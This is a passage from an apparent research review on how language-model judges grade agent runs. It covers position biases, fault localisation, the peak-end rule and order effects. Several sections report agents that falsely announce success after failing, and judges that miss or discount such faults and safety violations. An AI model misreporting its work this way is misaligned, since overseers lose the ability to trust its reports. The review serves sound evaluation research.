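| DianJin-R1-7B | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.5 | Middle |
| Fin-R1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | Middle |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 | Beginning and middle tie |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 | Beginning |

Six of the nine models score lowest on errors in the middle, and He and colleagues conclude that these errors are the hardest to find. But the advantage of the ending is clearer than the weakness of the middle. The simple averages across the nine models are 7.1 for the beginning, 6.5 for the middle and 10.4 for the ending, and one unusual model, GPT-3.5-turbo, considerably narrows the small gap between the beginning and the middle.

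There are other reasons to be cautious about this comparison. He and colleagues do not name its metric, which cannot be ordinary recall over the whole benchmark, because Qwen3-14B found 37.5% of all errors but scored at most 22.7% in any part. The comparison also leaves out GPT-4o, the best model overall. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues moved the same passage through the list, but He and colleagues left each error where it was, so the middle of a document may simply contain harder errors than the ending.

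Thinking did not remove the dip. Qwen3-14B without thinking scored higher in the middle than at the beginning. With thinking, it improved by 13 points at the beginning, 4 at the end and only 1 in the middle. Li and colleagues found the reverse for retrieval, where longer reasoning flattened the curve. The models are small, and larger ones could behave differently, but the contrast is a reason not to apply conclusions about retrieval to error-finding.

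Longer documents were harder too. The best model on each kind of document reached an F1 score (which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms) of about 60% on short industry reports and 9.5% on bond prospectuses, which were among the longest. Some of this gap must come from the type of document, since a prospectus differs from an industry report in more than length.

He and colleagues had five models look for errors in whole documents and in documents cut into chunks. The prompt asked for all error types at once and included a few examples. Chunking raised average recall from 28% to 38%, but precision, the share of flagged sentences that really contained the stated error, fell from 37% to 15%. The models caught more errors partly by flagging far more sentences, so recall alone can also be misleading when testing a judge on agent runs.

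### Faults inside agent runs

A judge can only notice a fault if the evidence is in its input. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) injected errors into the runs of agents that work with electronic health records. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and could not tell correct runs from those with errors that left the answer unchanged (a paired discrimination of −0.01). Showing the judges the record system's responses as well as the agent's actions raised discrimination by 0.39, and discrimination reached 0.75 when they saw the full trajectory. Changing the judge's instructions changed discrimination by at most 0.10.

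Most tool output sits in the middle of a run. If a developer shortens old tool output to save space, the judge will seem to miss faults in the middle when the evidence was not in its prompt. An experimenter who wants to measure attention has to check that the fault is still there.

A judge can detect a fault but blame the wrong step. This rarely happened in Mohammadi's six-step refund runs. When the fault was something the agent did, the step-checking judge named the right step in all 209 cases where it detected the fault. When the fault was stopping too early, 34 of the judge's verdicts named a step that did not exist in the run. An action the agent never took has no position in the run, so this kind of fault is hard to plot by position.

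Longer runs are much harder to judge. *TrajAudit* (2026), a system that uses language models to diagnose failed runs of coding agents, is least accurate on errors near the start and does much better on those in the middle. Depending on the model, it located the annotated error in 19–26% of cases when the error fell in the first fifth of the run, and in 54–57% when it fell between 35% and 65% of the way through.

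*TrajAudit* explains this by the contrast between good and bad steps. When an error comes in the middle, a judge can compare the sound work before it with the faulty work after it. After an early error, the agent builds everything on the mistake, so the record has no visible turning point and the judge tends to blame the step where the damage becomes obvious. This is a serious weakness when judging coding agents, whose decisive errors typically come early, as Zhao and colleagues found.

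These figures measure how well judges locate an error in a run that has already failed. They don't measure whether a judge would notice that something was wrong, or how much it would lower the grade. For example, a judge could take the right number of points off the cereal run but wrongly place the error on the thank-you page.

### Accuracy and trajectory length

The benchmark of paired tool-using runs that Wang and colleagues built tests judges on 1,171 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. The general-purpose language-model judges read both runs in one prompt and choose the better one. The scalar reward models, which developers train specifically to score outputs, read each run separately and return a number, and the run with the higher number wins. Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by the number of turns:

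| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 3.4 |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% | 4.5 |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% | 7.0 |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% | 6.4 |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% | 13.8 |

Both groups do best at 16–20 turns. Beyond 30 turns the scalar models are barely better than guessing, but the judges are still more accurate than they are on the shortest runs. (The combined figure for the longest runs, 57.5%, is not the average of the two groups, as it is in every other row, so one of the numbers may be off by a few points.)

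The curve probably reflects the kind of task as well as the length. Many of the shortest pairs test whether an agent should use a tool at all, and these average 2.2 turns. Longer runs come mostly from planning and error recovery tasks. A fair test of length would lengthen the same task, for example by adding harmless steps to both runs in a pair.

Sorting by token count almost reverses the pattern. Accuracy is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and drops sharply above 32,000, where several models do worse than guessing. The language-model judges' accuracy falls most steeply, while the scalar models' accuracy declines more gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges do worse because putting two runs in one prompt doubles the amount of text.

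That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence from the longest inputs. The benchmark's longest run has 29,622 tokens, so an input can pass 32,000 only by combining two runs. Runs average about 1,200 to 6,600 tokens, depending on the type of task, so very few pairs can be that long. A score below 50% on a handful of pairs could easily be chance.

Judges also differ a great deal in how much accuracy they lose on longer, harder pairs. On multi-turn planning, the easier pairs average 12 turns and the harder ones 21. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 64% on the easier pairs to 46% on the harder ones and Gemini 3 Flash's from 66% to 48%, while Qwen-Plus stayed at about 68–69%. The harder pairs also have more complicated constraints, and there are only 73 of them, so each score on them has a standard error of up to about six points.

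None of these results shows that judges overlook the middle. Wang and colleagues do not report where in each run the deciding difference falls, so a decline could come from any part of the run. The same is true of the web-agent analysis that Ameur and colleagues quote, in which judges passed far fewer of the successful runs in the longest third.

Some of the failures that Wang and colleagues describe involve position. When a user changes a request partway through a run, weak judges often reward the agent for carrying out the original plan. The judge may have overlooked the user's change in the middle of the run, or read it and given it too little weight.

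In their safety cases, judges seem more likely to be discounting faults than missing them. Judges often fail to penalise a violation at the end of a run if many helpful, harmless turns come before it, even though the rubric grades a run by its worst moment. Here, too, a judge may have missed the violation altogether. Reading its explanation would help to settle this, although a judge can notice a fault without mentioning it.

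### One flaw in one turn

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating these possibilities with an experiment on conversations. It generates pairs of multi-turn conversations about the same document, such as a machine-learning paper or a company's annual report. In one conversation the assistant makes no mistakes, and in the other it makes exactly one, in a single turn. The mistake is one of seven kinds, including contradicting an earlier answer, forgetting an instruction and refusing to answer a question that the document answers.

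The generator chooses the flawed turn before it writes the conversation. A separate check then discards any pair in which the flaw appears in the wrong turn or there is a second flaw. Of 1,200 pairs, 652 passed all the filters. The two conversations in each pair contain different questions, so a judge cannot find the flaw by looking for the one place where the texts differ.

Tang and colleagues asked 21 judges to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw, and gave credit only when all three were right. A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one pair of conversations about a filing by the agricultural company Monsanto, the assistant's second answer sounded informative but avoided the question. Seventeen judges chose the right conversation, but four of them blamed the wrong turn.

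*RankJudge* could therefore be used to test whether flaws in the middle are harder to find, but Tang and colleagues do not report accuracy by the position of the flawed turn. They break down their results by kind of flaw, the simulated user's behaviour and subject. The public data include the position of every flaw, so other researchers could do the analysis.

Any comparison of detection rates by turn would have to account for the kind of flaw. An assistant cannot contradict an earlier answer in its first turn, so the mix of flaws changes as the conversation goes on. Some kinds are also far easier to catch than others. On the benchmark's difficulty scale, the median unnecessary refusal scores 849 and the median failure to ask for a needed clarification scores 1,525. Detection rates could therefore rise or fall by turn even if position had no effect. The conversations are also short. The one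 that Tang and colleagues print in full has three turns, so only one turn is in the middle.

A second version of the test could distinguish between a judge that misses a flaw and one that detects it but gives it little weight in the score. The judge reads one conversation at a time, scores it from 1 to 10, decides whether it contains a flaw, and names the worst turn. If it names the flawed turn but still gives a 9, it has detected the flaw and discounted it.

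Tang and colleagues ran this version on 100 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest judge, scored the flawed conversations more than 4 points lower than the clean ones on average, while the three weakest judges took off less than 1 point. The scoring guide gives 10 to a clean conversation and 4 to 6 to one with a clear but moderate flaw, so the weakest judges were far too lenient. Tang and colleagues do not report how often those judges named the flawed turn, so it is unclear whether the judges missed the flaws or noticed them but took off too little.

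## Does the beginning or the end count for more?

Experiments on agent runs give mixed results. Some judges tend to pick the opening when asked which step ruined a run, and some rely too much on the closing message when asked whether the run succeeded. Either tendency could come from content rather than position, because the opening and ending of a run contain different things. Tests that separate the two better, by reordering the same content, use lists of adjectives and short chains of reasoning instead of agent runs.

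### Judges that blame the opening

The strongest sign that judges favor early steps comes from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, which studied customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks. A GPT-4o judge read the numbered steps of each failed run and named the one it considered decisive. One airline agent had 32 failed runs with six or more steps. The judge chose one of the first two steps in 18 of them (56%), whereas a random guess in a ten-step run would do so 20% of the time. The step labelled as decisive came, on average, 87% of the way through that agent's failed runs, and the judge matched it in only 6 of the 32.

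Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in what the label means. Most of these agents failed by omission. In a typical case, the agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. No step did any damage, so it is unclear which one a judge should name.

To label the runs, the researchers took a fresh copy of the airline's database, repeated the agent's changes up to a given point, and checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The decisive step was the earliest change that made this impossible. If no change did, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, meaning the transfer to a human or the last tool call. They found a true decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures in the largest collection (36% of airline failures and 2% of retail ones). The other labels are at or near the end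 of the run because of this convention.

The GPT-4o judge's instruction did not mention this convention. To test the effect of adding it, the researchers gave a different judge, Mistral-Small-24B, the original instruction and then a version stating that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up.

| Airline agent | Instruction to the judge | Average position of the step it named | Matched the label | Rule that always names the last step |
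| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Original | 14% of the way through | 41% | 88% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Convention stated | 54% | 85% | 88% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Original | 28% | 5% | 67% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Convention stated | 73% | 31% | 67% |

The new instruction moved the judge's choices much closer to the end and made none of its answers worse. The smaller agent's figures need care because 14 of its 34 failed runs had only one step, where any valid answer is correct. The judge's 41% accuracy before the new instruction also equals 14 of 34 runs, so it probably matched no labels in the longer runs until it knew the convention.

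Most of the early preference therefore seems to come from judges reading the question differently. A judge looking for the root cause may reasonably choose the step where the agent failed to look something up, even if the agent gave up seven steps later. Some of the gap remains for the larger agent, but the experiment does not show whether a bias toward the opening steps or ordinary misreading causes it.

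The same researchers found no early preference when they asked two models to find the first wrong step in written maths solutions, a task with a clearer answer. On average, the steps the models named were 41% to 55% of the way through, while the true errors were at around 39% to 43%. Both models beat the best fixed-position rule by 9 to 33 percentage points, depending on the set of problems. These were short solutions, not agent runs, but the results suggest that models do not blame the opening on every task.

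### A rule that reads nothing

The last column of the table is a positional baseline, the score of a rule that always picks the same place in a run without reading it. Always picking the last step was right for 67% of one airline agent's failures, 88% of the other's, and 96% of the retail failures. No method the researchers tested on these runs, including the judges, scored as high. The researchers therefore recommend subtracting the best positional baseline from a method's accuracy and reporting the difference, which they call positional lift.

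These high scores come from how the researchers assigned the labels. When they kept only the failures with a decisive step that replay could verify, the average position of that step moved to 42% of the way through the run. The best positional rule was then right 44% of the time, against 43% for random guessing, which does well because many of the runs are very short. Only 38 runs were left, however. The late decisive steps on airline and retail tasks therefore largely reflect the labeling convention and are weak evidence of when these agents go wrong.

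The same artefact can make a biased judge look good. A judge with a recency effect so strong that it always blamed the last step would score up to 96% here, while one that correctly traced failures to their causes would seem to favour the beginning. Comparing a judge's choices with human labels can also mislead if the labels themselves cluster at certain positions. In Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, always naming the second step in the automatically generated half is right 26% of the time, about as often as the best method in the original study. A run may also have several defensible answers. In TRAIL, a set of 143 agent runs with human labels, 81% of the runs contain more than one annotated error, and the average is four.

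### Confident endings

Evidence that the ending counts for more comes from agents that announce success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures it in 9,876 runs of customer-service agents and 1,879 runs of agents operating everyday apps through code. In domains where only the agent controls the tools, 45–48% of customer-service failures were false successes, compared with 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer also acts on the system. The rate was 76% among app-operating agents that made an explicit claim about their status.

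Language-model judges were poor at catching these cases. Advani measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even when the judges had the full task specification. According to Advani, the judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking whether the database had changed.

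In the cereal run, this judge would read "I have bought the cheapest cereal" and the thank-you page, but never compare the address with the request. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in runs where an agent narrates a plan and ends with a polished confirmation, although the booking returned an error. The researchers tried to reduce it by automatically rewriting the judge's rubric, using runs with known outcomes.

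On held-out customer-service runs, the share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5% with the new one. That is a cut of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half. The rates match 9 and 6 false passes among 52 failures, so the difference rests on three runs. If the two rubrics were equally good, all three would favor the same one by chance about one time in four. The experiment also used one small 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge. The result makes the direction of the effect plausible but gives very little information about its size.

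Judges can also be too harsh, even on runs that end reassuringly. In the airline and retail study, Mistral-Small-24B scored how likely each run was to have failed, from 0 to 100. It gave a score of 100 to 640 of 660 runs, including all 64 successful ones. Many tasks in that benchmark require no change to the database, so a successful run may end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one.

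### The ending or the words in it?

A false claim of success usually comes at the end because that is where agents report on their work. To show a position effect, an experimenter would have to find that the same claim raises the grade more at the end than elsewhere. Neither Advani nor Quinn and colleagues moved the claim, so their results can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its wording.

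Several findings suggest that judges respond to the wording, or more generally to surface signs of progress, wherever these occur. When Advani's judges read records of the app-operating agents' API calls (requests from one program to another), they relied on the amount of activity, which accumulates over the whole run. Their AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. Wang and colleagues similarly found that judges comparing two runs tended to favour the agent that used more tools, even when the tools were irrelevant, and to reward an agent for retrying after an error even if it repeated exactly the same failing call.

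Advani's best detectors were simple and word-based. They weight each word by how often it appears in a text and how rare it is elsewhere, regardless of its place in the run. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the customer-service runs and 0.95 on the app runs, and at the same flagging rate they caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The text of a run evidently contains strong clues to false success that do not depend on position, and the judges made little use of them.

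The judge's instructions matter too. Mohammadi's refund runs showed that a judge told to check every step can catch earlier faults despite a reassuring final reply, at least in runs of six steps.

Giving weight to the closing message can also be sensible. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its tasks and always says so when it does. If it also claims success in 46% of its failures, as in Advani's ordinary customer-service domains, a claim of success raises the probability that it succeeded from 50% to about 68%. If it does so in only 3% of failures, as in telecom, the probability rises to 97%. A judge that trusts closing claims equally in both settings will be roughly right in one and much too generous in the other. Correcting for position would not fix that error, because it comes from misjudging the agent's honesty.

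A direct test could use a smaller claim that makes sense in more than one place. The cereal agent might state that the delivery details are correct either at step 6 or in its closing message at step 10, with the rest of the record unchanged. If the second version earned a higher grade, the claim's position would be a more likely explanation than its wording.

### The same content in the opposite order

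In a 1946 experiment, Solomon Asch found that people formed a better impression of a person when the same list of traits began with the favourable ones. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair were described with the same six adjectives, three positive and three negative, but one list began with the positive adjectives and the other with the negative ones.

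When the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, they often gave both the same score. When the scores differed, the candidate whose list ended well usually won:

| Model | Higher score for the list that ends well | Higher score for the list that starts well | Same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 9.5% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 5% | 77.5% |

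This is a recency effect, the opposite of Asch's result. No sensible weighting can explain it, since the order of the adjectives carries no information about the candidate. The effect may look small for GPT-4o and Claude partly because a five-point scale hides small differences.

The pattern changed when the models saw both candidates in one prompt and had to choose. GPT-4o preferred the list that started well in 65.5% of cases and the one that ended well in 31%. Gemini split evenly, and Claude refused all 200 times, usually pointing out that the candidates were identical. GPT-4o therefore favoured the ending when it rated the material and the beginning when it chose between candidates made from the same material. Position weights measured in a judge that scores single runs may not hold when the judge compares two.

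The closest equivalent with longer content is the medical-reasoning experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which wrong steps lowered the grade more at the end of a chain than at the start. A slightly worse conclusion could explain this difference. The match between the conclusion and the reference answer makes up a tenth of the positive part of the grade, so a drop of 0.25 in that component would account for the whole gap before rescaling.

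The same study contains a result that looks like primacy. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the grade changed when they added one step to a chain. The second step added the most, 0.26 on average, and the gains then shrank from 0.08 at the third step to 0.01 at the fifth. However, the second step may complete more of the argument than the fifth does, in which case the gains would shrink even if the judge weighted every position equally.

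### First impressions of talks and last impressions of chats

Ratings of a long text can often be predicted from ratings of its opening. In *The Art of Audience Engagement*, Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash rate transcripts of 128 science talks, each 8 to 12 minutes long. The models rated each whole talk and, separately, its first 1%, 5%, 10% and so on. Ratings of less than the first tenth strongly predicted ratings of the full talk, across both models and five prompts.

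This does not show that the opening has extra influence on the full rating. A speaker who starts clearly usually stays clear, so the opening would predict the overall score even if a judge weighted every minute equally. Schmälzle and colleagues cut every slice from the start, so they did not compare openings with slices from the middle or the end. Their check against human raters has the same gap, because the raters read only the first fifth of 24 talks. A stronger test would join the opening of a good talk to the body of a poor one, or do the same with agent runs on one task.

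The main evidence on how people judge whole conversations suggests that the ending counts for more. In the six-turn chats of *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, people's marks for later replies tended to predict their final rating better than their marks for early ones did.

Early turns could matter less in these chats because they revealed less about a bot's quality. Every conversation started with the person typing "Hi!", so the bot's first reply was often a greeting. In a separate part of the study, people chose between two bots' replies at every turn, and the stronger bot's advantage was usually smallest in the first turn or two. A rater who gave those turns less weight would be sensible. The regression also had only about 70 final ratings for each of four bots, which is not much for estimating six weights.

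The procedure may also have produced some recency. People gave the final rating right after the last turn, and in the psychological studies the paper cites, recency is strongest when people judge the evidence without delay.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A judge's answers about earlier items can also sway its answer about the next one. To save money, developers often put many items through one conversation, so the judge's previous answers become part of its input for the next item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with twelve models and yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. Each model answered every question in a fresh conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which 90% of the answers were "yes", 90% were "no", or the two were balanced.

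Conversation history changed a model's usual answer in 15% of the combinations of model, question and history. Five earlier exchanges had about the same effect as fifty. Answers shifted about twice as much on questions that a model answered inconsistently in a fresh conversation as on those it always answered the same way. If a judge grading agents behaved similarly, its verdicts on borderline runs would probably be affected most.

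The size of the shift is more reliable than its direction. Temkit describes a pull toward the prevailing answer, and toward "no" overall. But under the published formula, the negative scores after mostly-"no" histories mean that the models answered "no" less often. In a separate measurement on two small models, using the code questions, every kind of history raised the probability of "yes", which agrees with the formula's result.

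Temkit also tested position directly by placing five exchanges with "no" answers at the start of a 50-exchange conversation, at its end, or spread through it. The other 45 exchanges were balanced. The average shift was −0.36 with the "no" answers at the start, −0.39 at the end and −0.38 when they were spread out. Temkit concludes that position does not matter.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. On the same questions, the same two models shifted by −0.30 and −0.45, an average of about −0.38, after 50 balanced exchanges with no block of "no" answers. The five exchanges may therefore have had no effect, wherever they were placed. A fair test would need a block strong enough to change the result on its own.

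Even a sound version would be about how one item's verdict influences the next, whereas position weight is about the steps of a single run. The two overlap when a judge grades each step in turn within one conversation, because its verdict on step 3 is then in its input when it reads step 4. For important decisions, Temkit recommends starting a fresh conversation for each item.

### Does a psychological model of order effects fit?

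Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992 in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, predicts when people will favour early or late evidence. A person holds a belief S between 0 and 1 and revises it with each new piece of evidence, whose strength s runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). In its version for judging whether a claim is true, the update is

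S(new) = S(old) + α × S(old) × s, if the evidence is negative, and

S(new) = S(old) + β × (1 − S(old)) × s, if it is positive,

where α and β measure how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. Bad news hurts a strong belief more than a weak one, and good news helps a weak belief more than a strong one.

This contrast produces recency. Suppose α and β are both 1, a judge's belief starts at 0.5, and a run contains one good step (+0.5) and one bad step (−0.5). If the good step comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the bad step comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The same evidence leads to a higher final judgement when the good step comes last.

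People who give only one judgement after seeing everything may proceed differently. Hogarth and Einhorn suppose that they use the first item as an anchor and adjust it once for all the rest, which produces primacy. When the items are complicated, people fall back on updating one at a time, so recency returns. In long series, sensitivity to new evidence declines, which pushes judgements toward primacy. For a mixture of good and bad evidence, the predictions are:

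| Series | One judgement at the end | A judgement after every item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short (about 2–12 items), simple items | Primacy | Recency |
| Short, complicated items | Recency | Recency |
| Long (about 17 items or more) | Toward primacy | Toward primacy |

The human chat ratings fit the model, which predicts recency because the series was short and people rated each reply as it came. The medical chains also fit if their steps count as complicated, though a spoiled conclusion would explain that result without any order effect.

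The results for the adjective lists fit the model badly. The lists are short and simple, and the language models gave one judgement at the end, so the model predicts primacy. But all three language models favoured the list that ended well when they rated candidates one at a time, and only GPT-4o's choices between two candidates showed primacy. The model could explain the single ratings if language models always update item by item as they read, but that would leave GPT-4o's choices unexplained. Whether the items count as complicated is also a matter of judgement, which makes the model easy to fit after the fact.

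The decisive-step experiments do not test it, because naming a faulty step is a different task from forming an overall belief. For agent training, the relevant case is a single grade for a run of dozens of steps. The failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues collected, for example, had a median of 27 steps. In this case the model predicts primacy, while the short-list experiments with language models mostly found recency. Extrapolating from six adjectives to 27 steps could therefore get even the direction of the bias wrong.

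## Do judges follow the peak-end rule?

Under the peak-end rule, only the most intense moment and the last one affect the judgement, whereas in Hogarth and Einhorn's model every piece of evidence does. Psychologists have tested the peak-end rule on people since the early 1990s. There is much less evidence on whether language models follow the rule, and it comes mainly from product reviews and conversations, not agent runs.

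### Cold water and short films

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known experiment, in which 32 male students held a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way, but the researchers then warmed the water over another 30 seconds to about 15 °C, still unpleasant but less so. Students reported their discomfort continuously on a scale from 0 to 14, and the average fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds.

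When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 students chose the long one. Their choice violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding moments of pain to an episode can only make it worse. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but their choice had little to do with that and depended more on the milder ending. Of the 21 students whose discomfort dropped by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat without the running reports of discomfort, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

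Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, tested monotonicity for pleasure as well as displeasure. They showed 32 students twelve nearly plotless film clips, half pleasant (such as penguins diving off a glacier) and half unpleasant (such as an amputation). Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each clip. The students used a slider to report how they felt from second to second, and after each clip they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

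Viewers did not reliably rate longer pleasant clips as more enjoyable. Waves breaking on a beach scored 50.9 in the 29-second version and 45.2 in the 100-second version, although the average viewer's feelings stayed positive throughout. With only 16 viewers per version, the result for one film is weak evidence, but in general extra length added almost nothing to the ratings of pleasant clips. Longer unpleasant clips were rated worse, at about 65 against 55, but viewers' feelings also worsened as those clips went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the most extreme feeling and the final one, a clip's duration had almost no correlation with its rating (0.06 for pleasant clips and −0.02 for unpleasant ones), a result known as duration neglect.

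The film data support the "end" half of the rule less well. For unpleasant clips, the final feeling added almost nothing to the prediction once the peak was known, because the worst and last moments were usually about equally bad.

An earlier experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman is closer to what a judge does. Participants saw a series of discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes during an unpleasant episode that someone else had supposedly gone through. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort to the same fifteen. So the effect also occurs when people rate an episode they did not live through.

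*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes to estimate the peak-end effect in people. The peak-end score correlated with overall evaluations at 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66), so it accounts for about a third of the variation. It predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend did, and duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end score. The two usually rise and fall together, so a high correlation with the peak-end score doesn't rule out that people are averaging all the moments.

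The rule has limits in people, too. Researchers who gave small gifts to 988 people aged 2 to 97 could not reproduce an earlier finding that adding a lesser gift after a good one lowers satisfaction. Kahneman and colleagues themselves expected people to remember some episodes mainly for how they began. The last moment may also matter only when people believe it is a real ending. In an experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Their feelings during the final conversation predicted their view of the relationship only if they believed it was over, and not at all if they expected to meet again.

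### What the rule computes

Suppose a judge, or a human, rates every step of a run from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). Three ways to turn the ratings q₁ to qₙ into one number are

total cost = (3 − q₁) + (3 − q₂) + … + (3 − qₙ),

average = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)/n,

peak-end score = ½ × (peak + qₙ),

where the peak is the rating of the worst step. Cost counts each step's shortfall from a perfect 3, because simply adding the ratings would favour any longer run, however bad the extra steps were. The table applies all three to two short runs, each with and without one extra step rated 2.

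| Step ratings | Total cost (lower is better) | Average | Peak-end score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In the first pair, the longer run has a worse total but a slightly higher average and a much higher peak-end score. A judge that prefers it violates monotonicity, but may only be averaging the steps. The second pair separates averaging from peak-end weighting. Its extra step is better than the shorter run's last step but worse than that run's average, so adding it lowers the average and raises the peak-end score. Only a judge that weights the ending heavily would prefer the longer run.

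In general, adding a step rated x changes the peak-end score by half the difference between x and the old last rating, as long as the new step is no worse than the worst step so far. In Varey and Kahneman's series, adding the 4 lowers the average discomfort only from 5 to 4.75 but lowers the peak-end value from 8 to 6. The larger drop fits better with people finding the longer series much less unpleasant.

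A judge is sometimes right to give the longer run a higher score. Unlike the last 30 seconds of warmer water, the last step of an agent's run can repair earlier damage. If the cereal agent notices the wrong address after ordering and gets the shop to change it, the grade should go up a lot. If it just opens the order page again and thanks the user, the grade should stay the same, but a peak-end judge would raise it.

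Researchers also define "peak" differently. The worst step is the natural choice for a run with faults in it. *Alignment in Time* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), which presents a scheduler that steers agents toward a high peak-end score, defines the peak as the best turn in the run. Under that formula, a disastrous turn in the middle can leave the score unchanged.

### Reviews and star ratings

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, applied the rule to language models, though the models are now several generations old and the texts were product and restaurant reviews. A small classifier scored the sentiment of every sentence from 1 to 5. For each review, they calculated the average of these scores and a peak-end score, with the peak defined as the sentence furthest from a neutral 3, and checked which was closer to the reviewer's star rating. On Yelp, the average was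 closer for 56% of about 35,000 reviews and the peak-end score was closer for 44%. On a set of app reviews, the average was closer for 39% and the peak-end score for 61%.

Next, they asked models to predict the star rating of 1,000 Yelp reviews. The table gives accuracy on each kind of review, averaged over five prompt wordings.

| Model | Average-like reviews | Peak-end-like reviews | Difference |
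| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 16.2% | 30.8% | +14.6 |
| LLaMa-7B | 36.6% | 42.3% | +5.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 42.1% | 53.9% | +11.8 |
| GPT-3 | 43.6% | 63.9% | +20.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.9% | 56.7% | −3.2 |
| GPT-4 | 59.6% | 60.1% | +0.5 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions resemble the peak-end rule. The table is weak evidence for that, because peak-end-like reviews may be easier to classify. The sentences of a one-star or five-star review are rarely all extreme, so their average is pulled toward the middle and the peak-end score usually fits the rating better. Clearly positive and clearly negative reviews will therefore tend to be in the peak-end group, and those could also be easier to classify for a model that weighted every sentence equally.

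The near-zero difference for GPT-4 is not reliable either. Lyu and colleagues tried two more prompts on the same reviews. In one, the customer wrote the review first and then chose a rating after careful thought, which should encourage averaging. In the other, the customer chose the rating first and then explained it, which should encourage the peak-end pattern. GPT-4 was about 17 points more accurate on the peak-end-like reviews under both prompts. If the wording had changed how the model weighed sentences, the gap should have differed between the prompts, so a gap of the same size under both looks more like a difference in the reviews.

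They also applied causal tracing to two of the models, LLaMa-7B and Alpaca-7B. This method estimates how much a model's internal activations for each sentence contribute to its final prediction. With the rating-first prompt, the peak sentence contributed 3% more than the average sentence in LLaMa and 39% more in Alpaca. Neither model gave the last sentence the extra weight that the rule requires, so they followed at most the peak half of the rule.

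*Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) traces a similar bias in reinforcement learning to the way some algorithms pass credit back along a run. The paper concerns how an agent values its own experience, not how a language model reads another agent's.

### Changing how a conversation ends

A small experiment posted online in September 2026 comes closer to the cold-water trials. The experimenter had Llama-3.1-70B condense some meeting notes into three bullet points and then had the user scold it for eight turns. There were three versions of the scolding, and each had six different four-turn endings, ranging from apology and praise to more scolding. Within a version, the first nine turns were identical.

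The model then read the complete transcripts in pairs and chose which experience had been "better to go through". The experimenter showed each pair in both orders and kept the answer only if it did not change. The apology-and-praise ending had an average preference score of 0.999 across its pairs, and the continued scolding had 0.082. Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results on its own conversations (1.000 and 0.031). The extreme scores partly reflect the filter, because close calls are the most likely to drop out. Llama-3.1-70B gave a stable answer in only 55 of 84 comparisons across the whole experiment.

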